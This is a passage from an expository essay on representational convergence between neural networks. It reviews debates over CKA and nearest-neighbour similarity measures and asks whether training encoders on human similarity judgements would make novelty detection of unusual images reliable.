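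*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that some measures of similarity between networks give higher scores to larger networks even when their embeddings are unrelated. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities of all pairs of inputs in one network with those in another. The score expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions in the embeddings. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, so reporting the best-matching pair of layers raises it further.

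To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and recomputed the score. They then measured how far the real score s exceeded a threshold τ that shuffled pairs rarely reach:

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

With a threshold of 0.25, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.20, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the strength of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and the strength of the language model stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

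Shi and colleagues dispute the claim about distances. They show that applying the correction to the best-matching layers can itself remove a trend. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the networks, CKA still tended to rise with language model size. They therefore regard convergence on distances as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes an intermediate position, that networks share a pattern of relations across the whole data set without sharing distances. But Shi and colleagues found that its main measure of this pattern mostly measures agreement on the single nearest neighbour.

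Networks may have similar embeddings even if they haven't learned about the same world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a CKA similarity of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the similarity came from the design of the networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging towards.

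*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two networks can arrange one set of inputs in the same way and still differ on others. For unusual inputs, this matters more than any of these measurements. Even perfect agreement on a million ordinary photographs would not show that the networks agree on the three-legged man. Agreement between networks also would not show that they agree with people. CLIP and DINOv2 could both place the man next to the politician while most people placed him next to somebody else.

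### Would human-like similarity make novelty detection reliable?

Training an encoder on human similarity judgements could improve novelty detection. If the encoder's distances matched people's sense of similarity, anything that looked strange to people would be far from the familiar examples, and a detector would flag it. For this to work, the encoder must learn about unusual cases from the training judgements, people must agree about those cases, and their judgements must suit the detector's task.

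The available training data give little reason to expect an encoder to learn about unusual bodies. THINGS has one photograph for each kind of object. AligNet's 10 million triplets use many more pictures, but the pictures come from ImageNet's ordinary categories, and the labels come from a teacher model that learned human judgements only from THINGS. Generating more triplets this way does not add human judgements about three-legged people.

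An encoder might still generalise from ordinary cases to unusual ones, but there is no particular reason to expect a linear transform to do so. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0.1 for a person with an extra leg and 0 for every training picture. The weights that multiply this number never affect the alignment loss, so only the penalty determines them. The naive transform's penalty would set them to zero, which would remove the leg's influence. The gLocal penalty would make the transform multiply the number by c, an average scale for the whole embedding, so the leg would keep roughly the small influence it had before.

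Training on odd-one-out answers could even bring the three-legged man closer to the politician. If the third picture is a teapot, almost everyone will pick the teapot, which trains the encoder to treat the two men as similar. Most random triplets contain very different things, so they mainly teach broad categories. AligNet tends to move pictures of the same kind closer together, which could make an unusual person harder to distinguish from ordinary ones.

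The studies measured agreement among people only on ordinary pictures. In Levels, agreement ranged from 61.9 percent for broad differences to 89.2 percent for category boundaries. In the experiment by Vo and colleagues, people usually counted an animal's extra leg correctly, but people can count the legs correctly and still disagree about what the picture most resembles. When asked whether the three-legged man is more like the politician or the three-armed bather, some people may compare the bodies and others the settings. If they split evenly, an encoder trained to match them would learn that the man is equally similar to both.

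People's answers might also change with the other pictures they see, as Tversky argued. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context, and that judgements may differ between individuals and cultures. None of these alignment studies measured how much people agree about unusual bodies, so this part of the argument remains untested.

Whether human judgement suits the task depends on what the detector is for. The gLocal results are the best evidence for using human judgement, because judgements about everyday objects improved the detection of other everyday objects. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that people's representations may not help in fields such as protein folding or drug design, where physical laws matter more than appearance. Laypeople may also be poor judges of which tissue slide is unusual.

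General similarity judgements may be the wrong data even for photographs of people. Researchers could instead ask people to compare only the bodies in order to find unusual anatomy. These judgements would probably help the encoder detect extra arms and legs, but they would not help it detect an unfamiliar object on the lectern.
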